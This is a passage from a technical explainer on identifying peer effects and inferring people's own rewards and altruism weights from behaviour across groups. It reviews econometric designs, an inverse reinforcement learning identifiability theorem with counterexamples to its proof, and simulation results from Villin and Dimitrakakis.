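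*Empirical Challenges with Peers-of-Peers Instruments in the Linear-In-Means Model* (Canen and Chadha, 2026) shows that very sparse networks are a problem too. People with hardly any friends have hardly any friends of friends, so the instrument barely varies. The method therefore works best in networks that are neither very sparse nor very dense. Even the sparsest network in the simulated school did not reach the point where sparsity is a problem, but real networks can. In a network of alumni ties in the US Congress, more than half the members had no ties.

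Canen and Chadha recommend a test that remains valid when instruments are weak. It checks each possible value of β and keeps those the data don't reject, so weak instruments produce a wide interval instead of a precise but wrong estimate. They used it to reanalyse a study of how allies and enemies affected each other's fighting in the Second Congo War. The original researchers had already suspected their instrument was weak. The new intervals are much wider and include zero.

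Some of this weakness may come from assuming that people respond to the plain average of their friends. A student may instead try to keep up with their highest-scoring friend, or take comfort from the lowest-scoring one. *Who Matters to Whom?* (Tchuente, 2026) uses instruments that depend on which friends matter. The observer predicts everyone's behaviour from traits that peers can't have affected, then uses the predictions to work out how much each friend would count. Suppose Dina has two friends with predicted scores of 4 and 8. Under the plain average they count equally. Under one rule that favours high scorers, the friend with 8 counts twice as much, and so do the traits of that friend's own friends. Tchuente calls this pattern of influence "propagation geometry".

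Two networks with the same links can therefore yield different instruments, and some of these instruments remain informative when those based on ordinary friends of friends do not. Tchuente tests them in simulations and on students' daily steps, sleep and grades. But the observer has to choose a rule for who matters before constructing the instruments, and if the rule is wrong, the observer will misjudge how influence spreads.

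### Random assignment

None of these designs reliably identifies peer influence if similar people seek each other out, which random assignment prevents. Dartmouth College began assigning first-year students to rooms at random in 1993, and Sacerdote (2001), in *Peer Effects with Random Assignment*, studied 1,589 of them. Staff sorted the students' housing forms into piles by sex and by their answers about smoking, music, late hours and tidiness, then shuffled each pile by hand and filled the rooms.

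The random assignment of rooms worked, since a roommate's score on the SAT mathematics test, which students take before college, did not predict a student's own (the slope was −0.025, with a standard error of 0.028). In some earlier data, from before the college assigned rooms at random, the slope was five times its standard error. An observer of those earlier students could have seen that able students had able roommates and wrongly credited the roommates for ability the students already had when they arrived.

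Sacerdote found that peers affected students' grades and whether they joined fraternities and similar societies, but not their choice of major. Only roommates affected grades, while the rest of the dormitory also influenced whether students joined fraternities.

Random assignment alone does not separate the endogenous effect from the contextual one. In the earlier example, each person's hours of horror equal their own taste plus half their partner's taste. Random pairing would let an observer measure those two weights, 1 and 0.5, without worrying that horror fans had sought each other out. It would not show whether people respond to their partner's taste or copy what their partner watches. Roommates also share surroundings after they move in, and a noisy corridor can lower both their grades. Sacerdote's evidence favoured behaviour after arrival over the skills and knowledge that roommates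 brought with them, but that is a judgement about which model fits better, which random assignment alone could not support.

Even the contextual effect is hard to attribute to a particular trait. Suppose students randomly paired with a smoker get lower grades. The pairing caused the drop, but the smoking may not have. Bramoullé and colleagues point out that smokers may also drink more or study less, and that random pairing doesn't separate the effects of these traits. To learn the effect of smoking, someone would have to change whether roommates smoke.

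Random assignment is more informative when it creates overlapping groups. Bocconi University in Milan randomly assigned students to a new class for each of nine compulsory courses. De Giorgi, Pellizzari and Redaelli counted two students as peers if they had shared at least four of seven of these classes, which gave each student a different set of peers. Students therefore had peers of peers who were not their own peers and whose traits were unrelated to theirs, so the researchers could use those traits as instruments.

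### Groups that people choose

An assistant will mostly see people in company they chose. Suppose the parent from the film example sometimes feels like a comedy and on those evenings invites the friend who likes comedies. The viewing history will show comedies whenever the friend is there, although the friend had no effect on the choice. The assistant would see a change of company followed by a change of behaviour, just as if the friend had influenced the parent. If the friend later dropped in unexpectedly and the assistant put on a comedy for that reason, it could be choosing a film the parent didn't want.

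Schools present the same difficulty. Ambitious students apply to selective schools, where they meet other strong students, but they would have done well anywhere. Researchers often adjust for each school separately, which removes the effect of whatever all its students share. But students in the same school can still differ in ambition, and ambition may have affected both where they applied and how they did.

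Sheng and Sun (2025), in *Social Interactions in Endogenous Groups*, model how students pick schools they like and how schools accept the best-qualified applicants until they are full. The model uses the school a student attended, and the others they might have attended, to estimate how much the student's unrecorded qualities are likely to have raised their results. Among 6,872 students in 53 Chilean high schools, correcting for this lowered the estimated effects of classmates' results by 10 to 45 percent, compared with adjusting only for each school. For most outcomes, selection accounted for more of the explained differences between students than classmates or schools did.

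Selection can also help an observer, as Brock and Durlauf showed in 2001. A student with modest grades who got into a demanding school probably has some strength that the records don't show. That hidden strength varies within the school and affects the student's own results. If classmates respond to it only through those results, the observer can use it to separate β from δ, just like bad eyesight in the earlier example. This requires a correct model of how people choose groups, so an observer with the wrong model gets both the correction and the separation wrong.

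An observer can look for signs that people choose friends partly for qualities the data don't record. If they do, friends who differ in age, background and other recorded traits should be unusually alike in the unrecorded ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Imbens proposed checking whether such friends also behave unusually alike once a model has accounted for recorded traits and peer effects. In their data, from one American school with 534 students, allowing for one hidden trait hardly changed the estimated peer effects. In Hsieh and Lee's data on 2,020 students, allowing for one hidden trait made no difference to the estimated endogenous effect, but adding a second lowered it.

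People still choose whom to stay with after someone else has assigned their group. Only 14 percent of the Dartmouth students kept the same roommate in their second year. Sacerdote reports that sociable students were more likely to stay together and academically able ones less likely.

Carrell, Sacerdote and West (2013) measured peer effects in squadrons that the US Air Force Academy had formed at random. To help the weakest cadets, they then ran an experiment in which they used these estimates to design new squadrons that placed those cadets with strong ones. The weakest cadets did worse than similar cadets in ordinary squadrons. Chan, Estrada and colleagues (2026) recount in *Estimating Social Effects with Randomized and Observational Network Data* that the cadets had sorted themselves into groups of friends with similar ability. The experimenters had controlled who was in each squadron,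 but not who spent time with whom. Bramoullé and colleagues also conclude from this failure that nobody should use such estimates to predict the effects of new groups without knowing why peers influence each other.

Chan and colleagues use this sorting instead of trying to prevent it. They studied high school students in Hong Kong whose teachers had assigned their seats, and who then chose their own study partners. Students are more likely to study with someone who sits nearby, but the seating plan is unrelated to their hidden strengths. The traits of seatmates, and of the seatmates' other neighbours, can therefore serve as instruments for what study partners do. Study partners substantially raised each other's mathematics scores.

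The method doesn't need a model of how students choose partners, which is an advantage over Sheng and Sun's approach. But it assumes that seatmates influence each other only if they become study partners. A seatmate who talks through every lesson, or lets others copy, would break that assumption.

A lottery can also help when nobody has assigned groups. Suppose a school draws lots for the exam coaching in the earlier example. Dina's friends may resemble her in many ways, but chance determines what share of them win coaching, and what share of those friends' own friends do. Dieye, Djebbari and Barrera-Osorio showed that an observer can then recover the effect of a student's own coaching, the direct effect of friends' coaching and the endogenous effect, even though the students chose their friends.

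This works if students respond to the average of their friends. If they respond to the total, popular students will tend to have more coached friends, and they may also have other advantages that affect their scores. The lottery must also not change who is friends with whom. Comola and Prina studied an experiment that offered savings accounts to randomly chosen households in rural Nepal, and found that the offer changed who dealt with whom. Their results suggest that researchers who ignored those new ties would underestimate the effect of the accounts.

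## Can changing partners reveal both own rewards and altruism?

Peer-effect designs measure how strongly people influence one another, but a value learner needs each person's own reward and altruism weight. Villin and Dimitrakakis give a theorem on when watching the same people in different groups reveals both, even if those people plan ahead and respond to one another. It extends the example of Ana and Ben, where the observer knew the partners' stakes, to an observer who has to work them out from behaviour too. The theorem's proof overlooks some cases in which that is impossible.

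### Why one person's rewards are ambiguous

Planning makes rewards ambiguous even for someone who lives alone. Suppose Nadia often spends an evening making soup and eats it the next day. A reward a day later counts 0.9 times as much to her as one today, so her discount factor, γ, is 0.9. Perhaps she dislikes cooking (a reward of −2) and loves soup (a reward of 10), so making soup is worth −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7 to her. Or perhaps she enjoys cooking (a reward of 7) and gets nothing from the soup. She would make soup equally often in both cases.

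An observer can turn one explanation into the other by potential shaping. The observer gives each state of the world a number, its potential φ, and replaces the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s with

r(s, a) + γ × (expected φ of the next state) − φ(s).

Let the potential be 10 when there is soup in the fridge and 0 otherwise. Cooking then gains 9, and the day with the soup loses 10. When Nadia leaves a state, she loses what she gained by entering it, so no plan becomes more attractive relative to the others. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that such shaping never changes which behaviour is best. It also shows that no other change is safe in every environment, apart from rescaling all rewards or adding a constant to them.

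People don't always choose what is best for them, so researchers often assume a logit rule. Under this rule, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the action's long-run value and β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. At β = 1.1, people choose an action worth one unit more about three times as often. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that an observer can then assign any long-run values V to the states and still find rewards that explain the behaviour exactly:

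r(s, a) = log π(a|s)/β + V(s) − γ × (expected V of the next state),

where π(a|s) is the probability of choosing a in state s. With 10 states and 4 actions, the observer is looking for 40 rewards. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only 30 independent numbers. The observer is one number short for every state.

### How a second environment helps

Suppose Nadia's fridge starts to fail, and half her soup spoils overnight. If she cooks for the sake of the soup, cooking is now worth −2 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5. If she cooks for pleasure, it is still worth 7. She would usually choose an evening out worth 4 over cooking in the first case, but not in the second.

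Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different environments reveal the rewards up to a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect any choice. Two levels of patience can work as well as two environments, because a less patient Nadia would lose interest in cooking for tomorrow's soup but not in cooking for fun. A new environment does not help if shaping can still produce one alternative set of rewards that fits both environments, as *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains.

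Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this requirement into one that a computer can check. Let Tₐ be the table of probabilities with which action a leads from each state to every other in one environment, and let T′ₐ be the same table for the other environment. For each action, write the block

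[ I − γTₐ  I − γT′ₐ ],

where I is the identity matrix, and stack the blocks for all the actions on top of one another. The observer can recover the rewards up to a constant if and only if

rank of the stacked matrix = 2|S| − 1,

where |S| is the number of states. The rank counts the independent equations. The unknowns are the long-run values of |S| states in two environments, 2|S| numbers in all, and the one missing equation corresponds to the harmless constant.

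Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid of 100 squares where an agent's moves sometimes went astray, more often in one version than in the other. The condition held, and they recovered the rewards up to a constant. In another grid, a wind blew the agent about, and no number of wind patterns was enough to recover the rewards. They prove that recovery always fails when part of the state changes independently of everything else, including what anyone does. A bonus for every windy day would leave behaviour unchanged, so behaviour can't reveal whether the agent likes wind. After watching the agent under four wind patterns, the researchers could still predict what it would do under new ones.

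### Partners as part of the environment

For each member of a group, the other members are part of the environment. For example, the consequences of pressing a lift button depend on whether a partner presses the same button or a different one. A new partner therefore changes the environment, as a failing fridge does, and can give an observer the same kind of evidence.

*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) describes the whole set of rewards that fit a group's behaviour. *MA-UITD* (2026) cites this work and notes that behaviour doesn't single out one of these rewards without further assumptions. Villin and Dimitrakakis add the formula for effective reward used throughout, and let the observer see the same people in several groups.

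Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that each group has settled into a quantal response equilibrium, in which everyone follows the logit rule given how the others behave. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced this idea in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* and proved that such an equilibrium always exists in the one-off games they studied. Villin and Dimitrakakis also assume that everyone has the same β and knows the others' own rewards, and that each person's λ is the same towards every partner. A person's own reward depends on the state and their own action, but not directly on others' current actions.

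In equilibrium, the behaviour of person i satisfies

log πᵢ(a|s)/β = rᵢ(s, a) + λᵢ·b(s) + γ × (expected Vᵢ of the next state) − Vᵢ(s).

Here b(s) is the partners' average expected own reward in state s, given how they behave. The last two terms are the change in long-run value. The equation is the same as the one for Nadia's cooking except for one new term, λᵢ·b(s), which does not depend on i's action. So someone who cares about their partners shows it only by steering towards states in which the partners do well.

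The rank condition has the same form as before, except that Tₐ now averages over the partners' actions. It compares two groups that both contain person i, and holds if the difference in partners makes i's actions lead to sufficiently different states. If the state includes the weather, which no one's actions affect, the condition fails for every pair of groups.

### The theorem and its proof

A single group would not reveal people's own rewards even if the observer knew everyone's altruism weight, because shaping leaves the same ambiguity as it does for a person alone. Observing two groups that satisfy the rank condition removes that ambiguity for a selfish person. For someone who cares about others, the observer could still raise that person's own reward in one state and lower the partners' rewards there without changing the person's effective reward. Villin and Dimitrakakis argue that this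 second ambiguity disappears once every person has appeared in two groups that satisfy the condition.

Theorem 1 in their paper covers the case where altruism is unknown. Suppose n + 1 people act in groups of n, and an observer sees each person in two groups. The observer can recover every λ exactly, and all own rewards up to constants, if and only if the rank condition holds for every person's pair of groups.

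Three groups can be enough, however many people there are. If five people work in groups of four, the three groups could be {1, 2, 3, 4}, {2, 3, 4, 5} and {1, 3, 4, 5}. Persons 1, 2 and 5 then appear twice, and persons 3 and 4 appear three times. If three people work in pairs, the three groups are the three possible pairs.

The proof asks what would happen if the observer raised λᵢ by some amount δ and tried to keep the predicted behaviour the same. The change adds δ·b(s) to the equation above, and something else has to cancel it in every group that contains i. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider three possibilities:

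- The long-run values could change. The rank condition allows them to change only by a constant, they argue, while δ·b(s) varies from state to state.
- Person i's own reward could fall by δ·b(s). It would have to fall by the same amount in both groups, so b(s) would have to be the same in both. They rule this out because the rank condition means that the partners behave differently in the two groups.
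- The partners' own rewards could shrink by the factor λᵢ/(λᵢ + δ). The partners would then have less reason to act as they do, so their own behaviour would no longer fit.

They conclude that no combination of adjustments can hide the change in λᵢ. But b(s) can be the same in every state, and partners who behave differently can still be equally well off. The proof also covers the adjustments only one at a time, although an alternative explanation may combine several. The examples below are a check on the proof and don't come from published criticism of it.

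### Partners with nothing at stake

Nadia shares a room with one other person at a time. Every minute, each of them presses a button marked "open" or one marked "shut". A shut window opens if at least one of them presses "open", and an open window shuts if at least one presses "shut". Nadia's own reward is 1 for each minute the window is open. Her partner is either Lena, who earns 1 whenever she presses "shut", or Rob, who earns 1 whenever he presses "open". Lena and Rob are selfish and don't mind whether the window is open.

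With β = 1.1, Lena presses "shut" three quarters of the time and Rob presses "open" equally often. When the window is shut, Nadia's choice matters only if her partner presses "shut", since otherwise it opens anyway. When it is open, her choice matters only if her partner presses "open". The table gives her behaviour for γ = 0.9.

| Partner | Nadia's choice matters when shut | Nadia's choice matters when open | Nadia presses "open" when shut | Nadia presses "open" when open |
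|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 75% | 25% | 62% | 54% |
| Rob | 25% | 75% | 54% | 63% |

The rank condition holds for Nadia. Suppose an observer tries other rewards for her, which change the long-run advantage of an open window by d when she is with Lena and by d′ when she is with Rob. Her own rewards must be the same with both partners, which requires 0.75d = 0.25d′ when the window is shut and 0.25d = 0.75d′ when it is open. Only d = d′ = 0 satisfies both equations. The condition holds for Lena and Rob too if the observer also sees the two of them together.

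But Nadia's choices don't reveal her altruism weight, λ. Lena and Rob each earn 0.75 a minute on average, whatever Nadia does and whatever state the window is in. The term λ·b(s) is therefore 0.75λ in every state, and adding the same amount to every state doesn't change her choices. The percentages in the table would be the same whether λ was 3, 0 or −1.

Nadia behaves differently when her partner changes, because Lena and Rob affect the window differently. But this reveals nothing about whether she cares about them, because neither of them gains or loses from what she does. If Rob caught a cold and began to suffer from the draught, a caring Nadia would press "shut" more often, but the observer could not have predicted this.

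### Partners with the same stake

Now suppose that Lena and Rob both like fresh air, so each one's expected own reward is 1 higher when the window is open. The observer can't tell whether Nadia likes fresh air herself or opens the window entirely for their sake, because the partners' stakes are equal, like Ana's and Carl's.

In general, if the partners are selfish and b(s) is the same in both groups, an observer can replace Nadia's own reward r with r − c·b and her altruism weight λ with λ + c, for any number c. Her effective reward stays the same:

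(r − c·b) + (λ + c)·b = r + λ·b.

The partners have to be selfish because a partner who cared about Nadia would respond to the change in her own reward.

Lena and Rob can keep pressing different buttons while being equally well off in each state, so a difference in partners' behaviour doesn't imply a difference in how well off they are. The formula of Cao and colleagues shows that for any way of behaving and any pattern of expected rewards across the states, some set of own rewards would lead to both for a selfish person.

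Switching to a partner who is always better off by the same amount doesn't help either. If Rob's expected reward were 2 higher than Lena's in both states, replacing Lena with him would add the constant 2c to Nadia's effective reward whenever she was with him, which would not change her behaviour. A difference in stakes, like the one between Ana and Ben, does help.

### Wanting the same thing more strongly

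An observer who has to infer the stakes can go wrong even when the true stakes differ. Suppose Nadia, Omar and Priya share the room in pairs, nobody pays them, and they act as if an open window were worth 1, 2 and 3 to them. At least two explanations fit this behaviour.

| | Own reward if all are selfish | λ if all are selfish | Own reward if all like fresh air equally | λ if all like fresh air equally | Effective reward |
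|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Omar | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Priya | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If all three like fresh air equally, Omar's effective reward is 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 with either partner, and Priya's is 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. Both explanations give the same effective rewards in every pair, and in the group of three, because the average of equal rewards is still 1. They therefore always predict the same behaviour. With β = 1.1 and γ = 0.9, the rank condition holds for all three people.

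The proof doesn't cover this case because several adjustments happen together. The observer lowers Omar's and Priya's own rewards and raises their altruism weights to compensate. Villin and Dimitrakakis are right that lowering a partner's own reward would normally change the partner's behaviour, but here raising that partner's λ cancels the effect.

An assistant that added up people's own rewards would need to know which explanation was true, as it would with the two parents who both chose horror. An open window is worth 6 in total to the three of them if they are selfish, but 3 if they like fresh air equally.

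Rivals are another exception. If everyone has λ = −1, each person wants only to do better than the average of the others. In any group, adding the same amount to everyone's own reward whenever the window is open then leaves their effective rewards unchanged. An observer could therefore recover how the rivals' own rewards differ, but not the part they all share.

All these exceptions depend on exact matches, so the theorem should hold for typical rewards, such as those a computer draws at random. If Omar wanted a tidy desk and Priya wanted quiet, their rewards would no longer be multiples of one pattern, and the explanation with equal tastes would fail. But people who live or work together often want similar things, such as a warm room or an early finish. When rewards nearly match, an observer with limited data would struggle to separate care from taste, just as a stake of 1.1 for Ben made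 the estimate of λ useless.

Rolland and colleagues warn that the rank of a matrix is very sensitive to small errors, so an observer who has only estimated how actions lead from state to state may find that the rank condition holds when it doesn't. They give a stricter test that allows for such errors. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify in practice and use statistical methods that work with whatever groups are available.

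### Help has to arrive later

The observer of Ana and Ben could learn λ from a single choice, because the worker's effort benefited the partner directly. In the model for agents who plan ahead, no action helps a partner immediately. If γ were zero, so that people ignored the future, λ·b(s) would be the same for every action, and altruism would not affect their choices.

This restricts the model less than it may seem to, since an observer can record what people did as part of the next state and attach the benefit to that state. *MA-UITD* points out that this works for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's reward depends on both players' choices. It also works for the horror film, which the parent chooses now and the son enjoys in the next state, when it is on.

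The delay makes the estimate depend on the discount factor, γ. Suppose someone is only just willing to make an effort that lowers their own reward by 1 today and raises their partner's by 4 tomorrow. Then 4γλ = 1, so λ is about 0.28 if γ is 0.9 and 0.5 if γ is 0.5. An observer who overestimates how patient people are will underestimate how much they care about their partners.

### A common unit for different people's rewards

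An altruism weight compares one person's reward with another's, so the two need a common unit. Dictator games use money. In the model of Villin and Dimitrakakis, the shared β sets the unit. One unit is the extra reward that makes a person choose an action exp(β) times as often, and the model assumes it is the same amount of welfare for everyone.

The unit for measuring rewards comes from people's random mistakes. If people always chose the best action, an observer could double all of someone's rewards without changing any prediction. Cao and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Amin and Singh, who assumed no random mistakes and recovered rewards only up to a constant and a change of scale.

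With randomness, choices reveal β times the reward, and the observer has to know β to separate the two. Suppose Nadia has λ = 0.5 towards two partners, but chooses twice as consistently as they do. An observer who assumes that all three have the partners' β will double everything she seems to want, including what she wants for them. The partners' own rewards come out correctly, so her λ appears to be 1. A partner with λ = 0.5 towards Nadia will seem to have only 0.25, because Nadia's rewards look twice as large as they are. In general, the estimate of i's weight on k is

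λᵢ × βᵢ/βₖ.

A careful person would therefore look kinder than a careless one with the same λ. Villin and Dimitrakakis later estimate β, but still assume it is the same for everyone.

Even a correct β for each person might not provide a fair unit. As Rawat and Rust explain, economists usually attribute the apparent randomness in people's choices to things that the person knows and the observer doesn't. On that view, someone whose choices look erratic may have more reasons that the data leave out. Behaviour can't answer the welfare question of whether two people who choose equally consistently also gain equally from one unit of reward.

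### Settled behaviour

A game can have several quantal response equilibria for the same set of rewards, although Villin and Dimitrakakis state that there is only one, citing a paper about competition between agents. Suppose two people choose between two cafés, and each gains 1 if they choose the same one. At β = 1, the only equilibrium is for each person to choose either café with equal probability. Above β = 2, there are three equilibria. At β = 3, each person chooses the first café 93 percent of the time in one equilibrium, the second café 93 percent of the time in another, and either café with equal probability in the third. The same equilibria exist in a game with more than one step if the reward for meeting comes a step later and is worth 1 after discounting.

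*On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) reports several equilibria of this kind even in games with a unique Nash equilibrium, the standard solution for players who make no mistakes. McKelvey and Palfrey proved a different kind of uniqueness, that a path of logit equilibria almost always singles out one Nash equilibrium as the randomness vanishes.

The theorem's main equation holds in each equilibrium, but having several makes prediction harder. An observer who knew both people's rewards exactly still could not say which café they would choose in a new town. Pooling data from different equilibria can also mislead the observer. If the pair met at the first café for half the year and at the second for the other half, each person would seem to choose at random in the pooled data. That pattern would fit a wish to meet of any strength, including none.

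Learning λ from behaviour depends heavily on the logit rule. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that, without further restrictions on people's errors, quantal response equilibrium can explain any behaviour in any one-off game, whatever the payoffs. An observer who doubted the logit rule would therefore need some other restriction on how people err to learn anything about λ from behaviour.

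People may also still be getting used to one another. An and Du (2026), in *DIML*, argue that this period can be more informative than settled play, since different incentives can lead to the same equilibrium by different paths. Their method infers hidden payment rules from how agents adapt, and they prove that it can recover differences between payoffs under a logit rule. Unlike the equilibrium approach, it needs a correct model of how people learn.

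New partners are also the least likely to know what the other wants. Nadia acts on the b(s) she believes her partner has, so if she thinks Rob enjoys fresh air half as much as he really does, the observer will estimate λ at half its true value. The theorem also doesn't cover the case where Nadia cares more about Rob than about Lena, because each new partner would then add another unknown, as in the worker's case.

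## How well does learning from several groups work in simulation?

The theorem assumes an observer who knows exactly how people behave in each group. A value learner with a finite record can only estimate that behaviour, so Villin and Dimitrakakis propose two methods for estimating people's own rewards and altruism weights from limited data, and test them in simulated games. Seeing people in several groups helped one method a great deal and the other only a little.

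Both methods are Bayesian. The learner starts with a prior, a judgement of how plausible each combination of own rewards and altruism weights is before anyone acts, and updates it as evidence comes in. There are too many combinations to try them all, so a computer starts from one and repeatedly adjusts it in a direction that improves its score, adding a little random noise each time. It therefore visits a range of plausible combinations instead of settling on one.

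### Scoring rewards by the behaviour they predict

The first method, the direct reward posterior, takes four steps:

1. Propose own rewards and an altruism weight for each person.
2. Combine them into effective rewards for every group in the record.
3. Work out the quantal response equilibrium for each group, which gives the probability of every action in every state.
4. Score the proposal by how probable it makes the actions that people really took, and by how plausible it was under the prior.

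The learner doesn't know how consistently people pick the better option, so it averages over a range of values for β.

In the earlier example of Ana and Ben, days with Ana do not distinguish the selfish explanation of the worker's effort from the moderately caring one (λ = 0.5), so a learner that saw only those days would have to rely on its prior. Days with Ben help because the selfish explanation predicts an effort of 2.5 and the caring one predicts 3.5. If effort varies around these values in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, a single day of 3.5 with Ben multiplies the odds of the caring explanation over the selfish one by about seven, and two such days multiply them by about 55.

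The third step makes the direct method slow, because the computer has to find a new equilibrium for every group each time it adjusts the proposal.

### Inferring behaviour first

The second method, the policy-oriented reward posterior (PORP), never computes an equilibrium. It first estimates how often each person takes each action in each group and state, by drawing many plausible versions of everyone's behaviour. This stage involves no rewards. Where the record has few observations, the prior pulls the estimates towards equal probabilities for all actions.

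PORP then proposes own rewards and altruism weights, and checks how close to optimal the inferred behaviour would be if the proposal were true. A gap function measures the shortfall, and the proposal's score is proportional to

exp(−c × gap),

multiplied by its plausibility under the prior. The number c sets how strictly the learner expects people to act well by their own lights.

Villin and Dimitrakakis try two gap functions. The first is the most that any person could gain by switching to their best possible behaviour while everyone else carried on as before. The second, the policy stability gap (PSG), compares how often each person takes each action in each state with how often they would take it under the logit rule, given the proposed rewards and how everyone behaves. Adding up these differences over all states gives a total for each person, and the PSG is the largest total. It is zero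 only if the behaviour is a quantal response equilibrium for the proposed rewards.

Suppose Nadia opens a shut window 62 percent of the time when she is with Lena, and a proposal implies that she would do so 50 percent of the time. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, is then 0.029. If everything else fits and c is 50, the proposal's score is about a quarter of the score for a perfect fit.

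With the policy stability gap, PORP is only partly free of assumptions about how people choose, although Villin and Dimitrakakis present it as free of them. The method allows for people who depart from the logit rule, but it still measures their departures from that rule.

### Random games

In the main test, each game had three players, 512 states and five actions, with randomly generated rules for how actions changed the state. Four simulated people could form four different groups of three. Villin and Dimitrakakis drew each person's λ at random from −5 to 5 and set their own reward to 1 for some randomly chosen combinations of state and action and 0 for the rest. A learner therefore had to estimate λ and 2,560 own rewards for each person.

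Every learner received 200 recorded games of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or split equally among all four, so any advantage of several groups did not come from having more data. The experiment also included two existing methods, adapted to use the formula for effective reward. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAMQL, which estimates how valuable each action is to a person, averaged over what the others tend to do, and then infers the rewards from these estimates. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced MA-AIRL, which models people as making noisy best responses to one another.

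The table gives the average squared error in λ over ten repetitions, on a scale where 1 is the error expected from random guessing.

| Method | Error in λ, four groups | Error in λ, one group |
|---|---|---|
| PORP with the policy stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| PORP with the other gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct method | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | not tested | 0.855 |
| MA-AIRL | not tested | 3.313 |

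The two existing methods saw only one group, so comparing them with the best result in the table mixes the effect of a better method with the effect of more varied data. The comparison within each row is more informative. With the policy stability gap, PORP's error in λ was about 15 times larger with one group than with four. Its error in own rewards was about seven times larger. (The column for own rewards has a factor of 1,000 in its heading that does not fit the stated scale, so only the ratios between its figures are safe to use.)

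Even the best result, an error of 0.024, is less precise than it looks. If a random guess is a number drawn evenly from −5 to 5, its average squared error is 16.7, so an error of 0.024 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.6, and 0.352 to a miss of about 2.4. A miss of 0.6 is small on that scale, but it could make one of Bruhin and colleagues' moderate altruists look like a strong one. The simulated people also cared about or disliked each other far more intensely than most people in laboratory experiments do, which probably made λ easier to detect.

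Villin and Dimitrakakis also ran smaller games with four players, 16 states and six people, who can form 15 groups. Five groups were enough to improve the estimates substantially. Adding more did not always help, because each group then supplied fewer recorded games. The direct method became less accurate as the total amount of data grew. A Bayesian learner with the right model should normally improve with more data, so the problem was probably in the computation. Villin and Dimitrakakis suspect that equilibria become harder to fit to larger records.

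### How the direct method managed with one group

In the three-player games, the direct method did almost as well with one group as with four. Its error was 0.059 (standard error 0.008) with one group and 0.040 (standard error 0.007) with four, so the difference could be due to chance. Yet a single group's behaviour is not enough to work out people's own rewards without further information.

The learner knew that every own reward lay between 0 and 1. Limits like these can rule out explanations that behaviour alone cannot. An observer who knew that none of Nadia's rewards were negative could reject the idea that she dislikes cooking and does it for the soup, without seeing her in a second environment. Limits can also reveal altruism. Omar acts as if an open window were worth 2 to him. If nobody's own reward can exceed 1, some of that 2 must come from caring about his partner. In the random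 games, the true rewards were all 0 or 1, the ends of the permitted range, which left little room for other explanations.

PORP worked within the same limits and did much worse with one group, so those limits can't be the whole explanation. The direct method also assumed the exact rule that the simulated people used to choose their actions. Its prior on people's own rewards was much narrower than PORP's, with a standard deviation of 1/40 compared with 1/6 on the computer's internal scale.

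In further tests with 343 states, Villin and Dimitrakakis found that both methods performed poorly when the prior on own rewards was either very narrow or very wide. When it was nearly uniform, the estimates of own rewards were no better than random guesses, perhaps partly because the sampling is slow to find good explanations without a fairly strong prior. The methods were much less sensitive to the prior on how consistently people choose, although they did badly when people's behaviour was almost random or almost perfectly predictable. Estimates of altruism depended more on such settings than estimates of own rewards did.

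An assistant in someone's home would have no such limits to rely on, because nobody can tell it the maximum enjoyment a parent could get from a horror film.

### A kitchen with unfriendly chefs

The second experiment tested whether the estimates are good enough to act on. Villin and Dimitrakakis built a small kitchen modelled on *Overcooked*, a video game in which players cook together. Chefs fetch tomatoes, put them in a pot, collect plates and deliver soup. They can pass each other ingredients or block each other's way to the pot. Their version has 3,420 states and five actions.

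Three simulated chefs took turns working in pairs. The first earned a reward of 1 for delivering soup, the second for either delivering or cooking it, and the third for cooking it. All were indifferent to each other or mildly spiteful, with λ between −0.25 and 0. Learners saw 1,000 recorded games, either all from the first two chefs or divided among the three possible pairs.

An AI then replaced one of the first two chefs. It pursued the estimated own reward of the chef it replaced, plus λ_AI times the estimated own reward of its partner. The experimenters varied λ_AI from −8 (extremely hostile) to 8 (extremely kind). The partner pursued their own true reward. For comparison, an ideal AI did the same task using everyone's true rewards. The last column of the table shows how far the partner's results were from those with the ideal AI, averaged over all settings of λ_AI and five repetitions.

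| Method | Error in λ | Error in own rewards | Error in partner's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| PORP with PSG, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| PORP with PSG, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Copying the chefs | none | none | 0.548 |

The errors in λ are weak evidence because all the chefs had a λ close to zero. If a random guess again means a number between −5 and 5, a learner that always answered "zero" would score about 0.0025, which is better than 0.008. The experiment shows that PORP did not mistake these chefs for strongly altruistic or sadistic people, but it does not show that PORP could tell one chef's λ from another's.

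An earlier experiment with a smaller kitchen gives better evidence on that point. In the 2025 version of their paper, Villin and Dimitrakakis simulated three chefs with λ of 0, 0.5 and 1, and PORP's estimates settled on the correct values as the data grew. But that learner had an easier task, because it was built on the assumptions that the chefs' own rewards were all the same and that λ lay between 0 and 1.

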